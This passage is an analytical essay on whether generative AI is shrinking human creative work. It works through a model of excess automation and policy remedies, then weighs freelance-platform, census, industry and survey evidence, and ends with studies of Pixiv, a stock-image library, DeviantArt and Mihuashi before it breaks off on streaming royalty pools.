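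One example in the paper has seven firms, an AI cost of 0.30 and *k* = 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 percent of lost wages. If the wage is 1, the saving *s* is 0.70 and the lost spending *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Together, the firms would automate 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35 percent, of tasks. Acting alone, each automates 0.70 − 0.35/7 = 0.65, or 65 percent, which is nearly twice the efficient rate.

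Suppose a market has seven firms, each with 100 tasks, 35 of them automated. One firm then automates another 30, which saves it 21 wages. Installing the AI costs it 15 wages and its own lost sales cost it 1.5, so it gains 4.5. Each of its six rivals loses 1.5, or 9 in all. If all seven firms do the same, each gains 4.5 from its own decision but loses 9 from the others' decisions, leaving it 4.5 worse off. Workers lose 21 wages for every 100 tasks, as their income, including what they recover elsewhere, falls from 75.5 wages to 54.5.

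In this illustration the firms still end up slightly better off than they would be without AI, gaining 1.6 wages when they could have gained 6.1. The size of *ℓ* relative to *s* determines whether they can end up worse off, much as the illustrator example depends on whether a presence is worth $20 or $10. If AI costs nothing to fit (*k* = 0), firms that automate everything are worse off than with no AI whenever *ℓ* is greater than *s*.

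Better AI makes the excess larger. A firm whose AI produces more per task than a worker can also take customers from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. Since all the firms do this, none ends up with a larger share of the market.

### Which policies work in the model

Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies, and only a tax on automation removes the excess completely. The table applies each policy to the seven firms, which start with 30 excess tasks per 100. The size of each policy is invented, except for the tax, which follows from the model.

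| Policy | Version tried here | Excess tasks per 100 | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Workers recover 65 percent of lost wages instead of 30 | 15 | Partly |
| Universal basic income | Any amount, paid to everyone | 30 | No |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100 percent | 30 | No |
| Profit-sharing with workers | Workers receive all the profits | 26 | Partly |
| Agreement among firms | Six of the seven firms join and keep their word | 5 in each member firm, 30 in the outsider | No, because members gain by leaving |
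| Automation tax | 0.30 wages per automated task | 0 | Yes |

A basic income gives people more to spend, but firms receive that extra spending whether or not they automate, so it doesn't affect their decision. A tax on profits doesn't affect it either, because the choice that earns a firm the most before a 30 percent tax also earns it the most afterwards. Retraining reduces excess automation because displaced workers who earn more also spend more, and it would remove the excess entirely if they recovered their full wages. Profit-sharing returns some money to customers, but they spend only half of it in the sector, and most of that goes to rival firms.

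The automation tax works by charging a firm for the part of the lost spending that falls on its rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.30 wages in the illustration. The firm then faces the whole cost of its decision and stops automating at 35 tasks. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. A government would have to know which tasks firms had automated to collect it, and firms might move the work abroad. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the problem and therefore the tax needed to correct it.

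Voluntary agreements may work better than Falk and Tsoukalas's model implies. In the model, each firm does best by automating more whatever the others do, so promises to hold back have no effect. But unenforceable promises did help the players in Elinor Ostrom's experiments. Her groups had only eight members, and the model's conclusion is more convincing for industries with thousands of firms that can't observe one another's automation.

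A more serious difficulty is that customers may gain some of what the firms lose. In the basic model, a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it, so when spending falls, firms sell the same quantity of goods at lower prices. Customers whose incomes have not fallen can then buy more, but the model does not count their gain. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain when AI raises output, and the same reasoning applies here. To that extent, the firms' lost revenue is a pecuniary externality, like the sales a restaurant loses when a competitor opens. The loss to society is clearer when displaced workers remain idle, because then nobody gets what they could have produced.

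### Why illustrators' spending matters little

The lost spending is tiny for a single creative trade. Illustrators work for cafés, publishers and junk haulers but spend most of their money on rent, groceries and other things that their clients don't sell.

In the market with 1,000 buyers, suppose that illustrators spend 2 percent of their income at their clients' businesses and find no other work. Each lost commission of $300 then removes $6 of sales, spread over all the buyers. If every buyer switches to AI, each gains $140 but loses $6 in sales, and less than that in profit. The $6 loss is far smaller than the $200 that each buyer loses when the illustrators' presence is worth $20. If illustrators earn as much elsewhere, as the example originally assumed, they recover their full income (*η* = 1) and no spending is lost (*ℓ* = 0).

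Losing illustrators and losing customers are separate dangers. A market can lose rare skills even if everyone who had them finds a well-paid job in another trade. If illustrators retrained as nurses, they could keep spending money at cafés, but that wouldn't help a publisher who needs a cover.

Lost spending could matter if AI displaced workers in many occupations at once. Falk and Tsoukalas say this would take larger and faster displacement than has happened so far. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the United States up to 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly affect a café's takings. In the extreme one, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, even though the economy grows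 by 15 percent a year. The café could then lose customers from every office nearby, whether or not it had used AI for its posters. The typical American adult in the paper's survey expects something in between, with cognitive employment down by 4 percent.

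## Have buyers replaced paid creative work with AI?

The examples so far started from the assumption that buyers switch to AI. Premise 3 is that enough real buyers have switched, or will, to shrink human creative work. The best evidence comes from freelancing websites, because clients there post small, self-contained jobs like the café's poster, and researchers can track demand from month to month.

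### The first months on freelance platforms

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied job posts on a leading global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. It compared jobs that AI could plausibly do with jobs that need manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 percent relative to the manual jobs. The arrival of image generators cut posts for image creation by 17 percent.

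A general slump can't explain these gaps, but one that hit writing hardest could, for instance if companies cut their marketing budgets first. Demirci and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks searches, to estimate how aware the public was of ChatGPT as a substitute for each kind of work, and found that demand fell furthest where awareness was highest. There is no obvious reason why cuts in marketing budgets would follow that pattern. The comparison could still overstate the loss if clients used the money they saved on copywriting to pay for jobs in the manual group.

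The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and offered higher pay, but average pay can rise even when freelancers earn less overall. Suppose clients post five logo jobs at $50 and five branding jobs at $500. If they use AI for four of the logos instead, the average job pays $425 rather than $275, although no individual job pays more and total spending has fallen from $2,750 to $2,550. A count of posts can also exaggerate the money lost, since the number of jobs here falls by 40 percent but spending falls by only 7 percent.

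Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found much smaller effects on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing platforms. As they explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they compared freelancers whose services AI tools could imitate, such as proofreaders and graphic designers, with freelancers in fields such as data entry, administration and video editing. After ChatGPT's release, proofreaders and others who worked with text won about 2 percent fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less. Freelancers exposed to competition from the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, both released in 2022, had losses of the same size. The losses were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after each release.

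Some of the gap between 21 percent and 2 percent may arise because one team counted job posts and the other counted contracts. Clients often advertise a job and hire nobody, and the posts that disappeared may have been the least serious ones. Hui and his co-authors also measured outcomes for individual freelancers, and when some freelancers leave a platform, those who stay have more of the remaining work to share. Their comparison group may also contribute to the gap, because if AI reduced demand for data entry too, subtracting that decline would understate AI's effect.

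Hui and his co-authors found that within each occupation, the freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and income than the rest, although the researchers had expected skilled freelancers to be safer. They suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of strong ones, so clients stop paying extra for a reputation. This is compatible with Demirci and colleagues' findings on the remaining jobs, because a complex job can remain available but go to a cheaper freelancer.

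The evidence is less settled for images than for text. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper about freelancers in Kenya, points out that Liu and colleagues (2023) also used Upwork data but found little disruption in image work. Liu and colleagues sorted jobs by the skills clients had tagged, whereas Hui and his co-authors sorted freelancers by occupation, so the result may depend on how researchers classify the work.

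Job length also seems to matter. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding by Teutloff and colleagues (2025) that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. This is what we would expect if buyers behave like the café owner, who uses AI for a quick poster but might still hire someone for a mural.

Even a fall of 17 percent need not drive anyone out of business. If ten illustrators usually get 130 commissions each and need 100 to stay in business, a 17 percent loss leaves each with about 108. They all earn less, but the café owner can still hire any of them to paint her mural.

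### What clients ask for now

The software has improved much since 2023, so the early studies may understate how much buyers now replace paid work with AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) follows Upwork posts up to mid-2026. It also sorts a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories to compare what people use AI for with what they pay freelancers to do. It finds that AI and freelancers complement each other, but the researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in that finding.

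Upwork posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Video and animation's share of all posts grew by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025. The next table covers the most recent year. The relative changes are calculated from the shares that Chin and colleagues report.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Relative change in share |
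|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.2% | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |

In the first four rows, the more people use ChatGPT for a type of work, the worse demand for freelancers has held up. Web design is an exception, since people hardly use ChatGPT for it, yet its share fell about as much as illustration's. Its clients may have moved to other AI tools or to website builders, or the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Of the 63 categories that Chin and colleagues compared over a longer period, 43 fitted the pattern.

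These figures are shares, so they can't show how many jobs disappeared. If AI reduced every category by the same proportion, no share would change. Chin and colleagues therefore treat their results as descriptive, not as proof of substitution.

Clients also post jobs that ask for AI skills or for improvements to AI output. One typical job combines AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Fixed budgets for these posts are about 52 percent higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. So the larger budgets probably reflect bigger projects more than better pay.

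A job that survives may also contain less human work than it used to. Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. One graphic designer said a logo that once took three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. If a client still hires him, the platform's data show no lost job, even though the same number of logos can now provide work for far fewer designers.

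### Why artists' pay has held up in national statistics

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found no fall in artists' incomes in American data from 2017 to 2024. Incomes should have fallen if buyers were abandoning human creators everywhere. The study, published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026, rates occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or assist with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

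Makridis then compared artistic occupations with high and low scores before and after ChatGPT came out. The effect on earnings was close to zero, and slightly positive in some versions of the analysis. Employment grew more slowly in the high-scoring occupations in 2023, but only in some versions, so this result is weak evidence either for or against harm.

These results may differ from those of the platform studies because employers adjust more slowly than clients do. A magazine that needs fewer drawings can stop commissioning them immediately, but its staff illustrator has a contract and other duties, such as briefing printers and correcting proofs. Part of Makridis's data comes from employers' payrolls, which would not show lost freelance commissions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Makridis also used the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes the self-employed,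 and found no clear fall in earnings there either.

The losses may be too small to show up in a survey of total income. If a designer gets a fifth of her income from Upwork and loses 5 percent of that, her total income falls by 1 percent. National surveys of a few artistic occupations can't reliably detect a change that small, and they can't separate it from normal fluctuations in freelance income.

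Another problem is that the index measures what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. Composers score highest, but film directors may be slow to replace them. The index also concerns language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. If illustrators score low on the index, they end up in the comparison group, and any work they lose to image generators makes AI's effect look smaller than it is.

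Artists' average earnings can also stay level while the lowest earners lose income. An illustrator who gives up and becomes a teacher, for example, no longer counts as an artist. If she was among the lowest earners, her departure raises the average, just as the disappearance of the $50 logos raised the average fee.

Makridis's clearest result is that, in the census data, artists in the high-scoring occupations worked longer hours from 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023, but part of that gain faded the following year. Longer hours without a matching rise in income would mean lower hourly pay, which an analysis of yearly earnings can't show. ChatGPT is unlikely to have started the increase in hours, because it came out at the end of November 2022.

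AI had probably not caused a general collapse in American artists' incomes by 2024. Makridis describes the findings as cautiously optimistic but warns, in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), that they cover only the early days of the technology.

### More than 200,000 lost jobs

Figures for whole industries extend further and look much worse. Politano (2026) calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Media employment has fallen comparably only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

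Politano thinks that the clearest sign of AI's influence is the contrast with live entertainment. Every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs, while in-person entertainment is growing at a healthy pace. This is an informal version of difference-in-differences, but here the assumption of parallel trends is hard to believe. Newspapers and magazines had been shedding jobs for decades before ChatGPT, and most of the other causes that Politano names also affect recorded media and spare concerts:

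- **Mergers in Hollywood.** Two studios that combine need only one marketing department, whatever software it uses.
- **Work moving abroad.** Foreign crews get the jobs that American crews lose. This hurts the Americans but does not reduce human creative work as a whole, so it gives no support to premise 3.
- **Competition from social media.** Viewers who leave television for amateur video often move from one group of human creators to another. Many of these creators work for themselves and so don't appear in payroll figures. AI has a part in this too, since a growing share of what people watch online is AI-generated or AI-assisted.
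- **The move to streaming.** Studios have struggled to earn as much from streaming as they did from cinemas and cable television.

AI was also probably not the main cause of the early losses in film, because no software could produce convincing footage in 2022. It is harder to rule out in graphic design and broadcasting, where employment had been fairly steady before the recent downturn, so an older trend can't explain the losses. Politano does not estimate AI's share, and notes that media companies have reasons not to disclose using it. They fear a public backlash, and disclosure could weaken their claim to copyright in the result.

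Job losses that coincided with the spread of AI have misled people elsewhere. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Humlum and Vestergaard on Denmark, where employment fell among early-career workers but AI adoption was not the main reason.

Politano's figures don't contradict those of Makridis, because Politano's cover industries and Makridis's cover occupations. Politano counts the accountants and drivers who work for a film studio, but Makridis does not. Self-employed illustrators appear in the census data that Makridis used but probably not in a count of studio jobs. Makridis's data also end in 2024, so they miss about half of Politano's period.

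Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. But Adobe sells creative software with AI features, and the comparison could easily reflect seasonal changes. Advertisements can also rise while employment falls, for example when people leave faster than companies replace them.

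### What creators themselves report

Illustrators sometimes learn from a client why the work stopped, which platform data can't show. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI. The figure for 2025 was 32 percent, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

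Illustrators who lost a single commission and those who lost their livelihood are counted the same way in the headline question. The question also appears to cover losses at any time, so the figure should rise a little every year as long as any illustrator loses work to AI for the first time. If similar people answered in both years, the rise of 14 percentage points therefore means that more people have been affected, but it doesn't show that losses per person have grown.

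Members of the Association of Illustrators who had lost work had more reason to answer its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, than those who hadn't. In its invitation, the association told illustrators that their answers would support campaigning and talks with government, and asked them to pass the link on to colleagues, agents and graduates. It also asked to hear from people whom AI had not affected at all, but someone with no complaint is less likely to complete a ten-minute survey.

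According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered a survey, and 58 percent of them, or roughly 350 people, said they had lost work to generative AI. The share of all members who lost work could range from 12 percent, if none of the 2,400 who didn't reply had lost any, to 92 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule out most of the values between them.

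The photographers also reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year. So most respondents to a survey can have lost work to AI even though the group as a whole is earning more. Premise 3 is about the net change, and a count of lost jobs leaves out any gains.

Surveys in other creative trades have the same weaknesses, and some of them count fears rather than losses:

| Group | What respondents reported | Source |
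|---|---|---|
| UK authors | 86% say AI has reduced their earnings | *Brave New World?*, 2026 |
| UK literary translators | 43% say AI has reduced their earnings; 36% had commissions cancelled or redirected | *Brave New World?*, 2026 |
| UK musicians | Almost three-quarters believe that unregulated AI threatens their living | *Brave New World?*, 2026 |
| UK photographers | 58% have lost work | Association of Photographers, 2026 |
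| UK illustrators | 46% have lost work | Association of Illustrators, 2026 |

*Brave New World?* is a report by a coalition of creators' organisations that want the British government to regulate AI, according to Creative Boom's article of the same name. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives the report's figures for authors and translators, and Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* gives its figure for musicians. Some of the numbers may be older than the report. Its figures of 36 percent for translators and 26 percent for illustrators match a 2024 survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, in which a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators had lost work, according to WritersServices. If the report reused that survey's results, the match is not evidence that nothing changed in the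 following two years.

The surveys show how buyers use AI better than they show how many do. In the illustrators' survey, 62 percent had received AI images as part of a client's brief, and 36 percent had been hired to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. About three in ten had faced pressure to lower their fees. In a British study described in Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, participants likewise said that employers often asked them to review AI output instead of making original work, and valued the work less. These clients still pay people, but they have replaced the part of the job in which the illustrator would have come up with the ideas, and a count of commissions wouldn't show that change.

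Comparisons within a survey are also somewhat more reliable than its totals, provided the same bias affects both groups. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The association warns in its report against blaming AI for all of the profession's troubles, since illustrators also face a weak economy and long-standing pressure on creative budgets.

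Self-selection probably makes the share of affected illustrators look too high, but losses that illustrators never hear about make it look too low. An illustrator can report a cover that a publisher cancelled and explained, but not a poster that a café owner generated with AI and would otherwise have hired her to draw.

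## Do artists withdraw when AI images enter their market?

Lost sales reduce the supply of human work only if creators respond by making less. An illustrator who loses the café's poster commission may spend the evening on another drawing and post it online. Crowding out occurs when human creators produce less, or leave, because AI-made works have entered their market. Sites where artists share or sell pictures are a good place to look for it because they record what each artist uploads and when.

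### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for sharing art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics), with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022 an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. DALL-E and Midjourney were already available but had made little difference to Pixiv. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated.

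AI accounted for only 4 percent of new comics. A comic needs the same character in panel after panel, and the software of 2022 couldn't draw one consistently. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, asked NovelAI twice for a character in a business suit playing the guitar, and the guitar straps and shirt buttons came out different. Readers would notice such differences between two panels of one story, even though they wouldn't matter in separate pictures.

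Because of this weakness, the researchers could use comic artists as a comparison group. Comic artists use the same site as illustrators and have the same busy and quiet seasons, but they faced little competition from AI. Uploads by the two groups had moved together in the months before the launch. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator posted about 1.6 pictures a month, so this is roughly one fewer picture every six months.

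Less than half a percent of the established illustrators began using AI for most of their posts. Newcomers supplied about 90 percent of the AI images, and those who worked mainly with AI each posted about 15 illustrations a month. Among established artists, the busiest cut back most. The top 1 percent, who had been posting about 12 or more pictures a month, posted about 15 percent fewer, while the less active half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, though they call this speculative.

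Relative to comic artists of the same type, uploads fell by 14.3 percent among illustrators who used Pixiv to sell something, such as subscriptions or books, and by 9.4 percent among other illustrators. But commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists', and commercial illustrators' uploads rose by about 6 percent relative to other illustrators'. AI therefore caused a larger fall among commercial illustrators only if whatever raised commercial comic artists' uploads would otherwise have raised theirs too.

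After the launch, artists had a reason to post less, because human-made illustrations gained roughly 30 percent fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics. Viewers bookmark pictures they like, and artists try to turn that attention into subscriptions and commissions. Much of the drop could come from bookmarks being spread over more images. If viewers save as many illustrations as before, and AI images make up 22 percent of the supply and are equally popular, each human drawing loses 22 percent of its bookmarks.

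Most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing franchises, so Kim and colleagues also compared franchises with different levels of exposure to AI. AI images of characters from the video game *Genshin Impact* were very common, while there were hardly any from *Detective Conan*. They measured exposure by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations in each franchise after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. If AI added one picture for every two that people used to post, the estimates imply that bookmarks per illustration would fall by about 45 percent more than in a franchise with no AI images, but uploads by only about 7 percent more. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads is weak enough that chance could explain it.

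Attention to artists' work on Pixiv therefore fell much more than the amount of work they shared. Artists who depend on income from their drawings might respond differently, because only about 2 percent of the illustrators were commercial, and hobbyists may be more willing to carry on with a smaller audience.

The 15 percent of illustrators whose franchises had attracted the most AI images began drawing from more franchises, for example by adding characters from *Naruto* to those from Pokémon. This lowers the risk that AI will crowd everything they draw. The change was small. They drew from an average of 0.06 more franchises a month, when most artists posted pictures from only one. Illustrators who had relied on the labels most popular with AI users, such as descriptions of hair or clothing, also used those labels a little less.

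### A picture library that let AI in

Stock-image libraries are closer to the café owner's market because their customers pay. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest, where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy monthly subscriptions for a set number of pictures. The creator receives a third of the net price. If a $30 plan covers ten pictures, the creator earns $1 for each one used. All pictures cost the same, so sellers of AI images can't undercut photographers.

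In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the rule took effect six months later. For legal reasons, it continued to ban AI images that featured real brands. Goldberg and Lam therefore compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. The table shows their estimates after AI images went on sale, alongside the revised estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026).

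| Change relative to branded searches | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The introduction to the 2025 version reports that images grew by 78 percent and sales by 39 percent. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases, so the table shows them converted to ordinary percentages.

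Both versions show human artists withdrawing while the market as a whole expands, but much of the withdrawal came before the new rule took effect. In the six months between its announcement and its start, output without AI fell by 14 percent and the number of artists working without AI fell by 16 percent. The platform did not yet accept AI images, so they can't have taken those artists' sales. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose out, and some customers may have started generating their own pictures elsewhere. Competition fits the fall in human sales better than it fits this early withdrawal, since that fall grew from 13 percent before AI images were on sale to 32 percent afterwards.

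Two features of the comparison could exaggerate the withdrawal. A photographer who switches entirely to AI disappears from the count of artists working without it, although she is still in the market and may be doing well. And if photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups, the comparison group would grow at the other group's expense. Goldberg and Lam tried to reduce this second problem by matching ordinary searches with branded ones that looked as different as possible, which reduced the estimated fall in human output from 20 percent to about 13 percent.

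Human output fell by about 17 percent in searches that mainly return pictures of people, compared with 23 percent in other searches. One possible reason is that the platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which may be harder to provide for an AI-generated face.

Goldberg and Lam also warn that AI took over niche markets almost completely, but their detailed estimates are less alarming. In searches with fewer than 374 pictures before the change, total output rose by about 163 percent and human output fell by 13 percent. In larger searches, total output rose by 85 percent and human output fell by 25 percent. So AI became more dominant in the niches mainly because it added pictures, many of which nobody had been making, and human artists withdrew less there than elsewhere. In the revised study, Goldberg finds that people who work without AI respond by moving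 into niches. Across all the ordinary searches in the 2025 version, these people still made 64 percent of new images after the change.

The increase in variety was also smaller than the 28 to 35 percent given in Goldberg and Lam's introduction, which seems to have a misplaced decimal point. On their main numerical measure, the similarity of new images to older ones fell by 0.023 from an average of about 0.66, or roughly 3.5 percent, and their other measures give similar results. According to Goldberg's revision, the AI images also cluster closely together, which may limit what they add for buyers.

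### Hiding work and selling it more cheaply

DeviantArt, one of the largest online art platforms, introduced an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and at first allowed it to train on members' work by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared digital artists who did not use AI with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. The digital artists' posts fell by 21 percent relative to the craft makers' posts. However, artists who upload less to one site may still be drawing as much as before.

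Lin then looked at 1,467 artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24 percent less on DeviantArt, but their posting on Instagram did not clearly change. They seem to have kept making pictures but withheld some from DeviantArt, the site that had angered them. Lin found no sign that AI art was drawing viewers away from them. Chinese artists reacted similarly when the art site LOFTER introduced a generator. As Lin recounts, Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023) found that artists there published 40 to 50 percent fewer works and did not return to their old habits when LOFTER removed the tool.

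This kind of withholding is a loss to DeviantArt's visitors, but it isn't crowding out. It may also have happened on Pixiv, where Kim and colleagues could not see whether illustrators were posting elsewhere. Protest is a less complete explanation on Pixiv, because artists there lost viewers, as measured by bookmarks, and lost the most in the franchises with the most AI images. But an artist may upload less for both reasons, and upload counts can't separate them.

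Commissioned artists in China had a very different experience. Three days after NovelAI launched its generator, hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used this leak in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* to study Mihuashi, a leading Chinese website where clients commission artists. They compared orders for full-length drawings of anime characters, which NovelAI could produce, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it could not do well.

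After the leak, the average price of a character drawing fell by about 47 percent relative to wallpapers, but the number of orders more than tripled and total revenue rose by about 76 percent. (The published figures of 64, 121 and 56 percent are also differences in logarithms.) Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders placed after it. The growth came mainly from individuals buying pictures for their own use, many of whom had presumably found the old prices too high.

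This is evidence against crowding out, but it may reflect how Mihuashi works. Clients there choose an artist and then ask for changes, and the software of the time was poor at small corrections. People with no training could fill Pixiv or a picture library with AI images, but on Mihuashi, AI probably reached buyers through artists who already knew how to deal with clients.

However, the result comes from comparing just one category with one other, so anything else that made character drawings popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. Revenue also doesn't show whether artists are better off. At 47 percent less per order, an artist has to finish nearly two drawings to earn what she used to earn from one. She earns more per hour if AI has more than halved the time each drawing takes, but Zhang and colleagues had no data on hours.

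### Buyers gain while artists leave

Data from the picture library and Pixiv give some support to premise 3, that AI is shrinking human creative work, but the falls are moderate and the data from Mihuashi point the other way. Premise 4 requires the shared loss to exceed the private savings, and the same data contain evidence on both sides. The library's subscribers paid no less per picture after the change, yet they chose AI images in large numbers, presumably because some suited them better. Mihuashi's clients paid about half as much. On Pixiv, new AI illustrations attracted 63 bookmarks a month on average, not far below the 75 for new human ones.

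The library's customers may have gained less than the growth in sales suggests. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, not how many times, and they assumed that any sale happened in the month the picture was published. If a subscriber who would have chosen an old photograph picks a new AI image instead, recorded sales of new pictures rise even though she buys no more than before. They think that most pictures sell only once, because buyers want images that others haven't used, but buyers could still be switching from old pictures to new ones.

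How much buyers lose depends on which artists leave. Goldberg and Lam estimated each picture's appeal with a program trained on data from before the change to predict which pictures would sell. The average appeal of new human-made pictures rose slightly afterwards, which suggests that the artists who left were mostly those whose work sold poorly. In the invented market of ten illustrators, buyers could lose less from such departures than they save, at least at first. On Pixiv, by contrast, the most active artists cut back the most, though they were not necessarily the most skilled.

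In the revised figures, 29 percent fewer artists share 28 percent fewer sales. Those who remain sell about as much on average as before, so the withdrawal could stop and the market could settle at a smaller size. The 2025 estimates are less reassuring, because sales fell by 32 percent and the number of artists by only 22 percent, which leaves the remaining artists with about 12 percent fewer sales on average.

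None of these comparisons can settle premise 4, because they can't measure the value of drawings that artists didn't make. If an artist never draws an unusual picture that would have given other illustrators ideas, that loss doesn't appear in data on bookmarks or sales.

### After 2023

All these events took place in 2022 and 2023, and image models have since overcome some of the weaknesses the studies relied on. The models can now keep a character's face and clothes consistent from one picture to the next. Comic artists, who were a sensible comparison group in 2022, may therefore now face the same competition as illustrators, and a repeat of the Pixiv study would miss any harm common to both. Newer models can also change one detail of a picture on request, which Mihuashi's clients still needed an artist to do.

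In May 2023, Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads of AI images and changed how viewers could filter them, which may have returned some attention to human artists. Kim and colleagues ended their analysis before then to avoid mixing the effects of these changes with those of AI images entering the market. The pattern may also differ in books and music, where creators depend more on royalties.

Newer evidence on visual artists is mainly self-reported. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports a survey of 378 verified professionals. Most strongly opposed using generative AI, and many described pressure from clients, bosses or colleagues to use it. Respondents also reported more stress and fewer job opportunities. Verification excludes non-professionals, but it doesn't remove the self-selection that affects the trade surveys. No study of an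 image platform seems to have checked these reports against upload or sales records from 2025 or 2026.

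## Do AI-made books and music cut what other creators earn?

Novelists and musicians depend more on royalties than illustrators do, so they are more exposed to losing income when AI-made works attract some of the readers and listeners they would otherwise have had. The loss is easiest to calculate when a platform pays everyone from a shared pool.

### How a shared pot divides

Suppose a music service sets aside $1,000,000 a month for royalties and its subscribers play 100 million tracks, so each play earns one cent. If 10 million of those plays shift to AI tracks, the owners of those tracks collect $100,000 and everyone else's combined income falls by 10 percent, to $900,000. New subscribers could make up the loss, but a tenth of their money would also go to the owners of AI tracks, so total royalties would have to grow by about 11 percent.

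Musicians can also lose income even if they keep all their listeners. Subscribers might play human-made music as much as before but also leave AI tracks running while they sleep, adding 10 million plays to the existing 100 million. Each play then earns about 0.91 cents instead of 1 cent, so every musician's streaming income falls by 9 percent. If listeners switch to AI music instead, the loss falls mainly on the musicians they stop playing, so a blues guitarist might lose a third of her royalties while a string quartet loses nothing.

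A bot that plays a track all night has the same effect as the sleeping subscriber. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that every fraudulent payment leaves less for artists, labels and publishers. The American law firm Venable (2026) thinks the main danger of cheap AI tracks is that they change people's incentives. Fake plays spread over thousands of tracks are probably harder to spot than the same number on a single track.

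The shared pot is the nearest thing in creative work to Hardin's pasture. Suppose 1,000 musicians with ten tracks each share the $1,000,000, and listeners spread their plays evenly over all the tracks. Any musician can use AI to make ten more tracks for $200.

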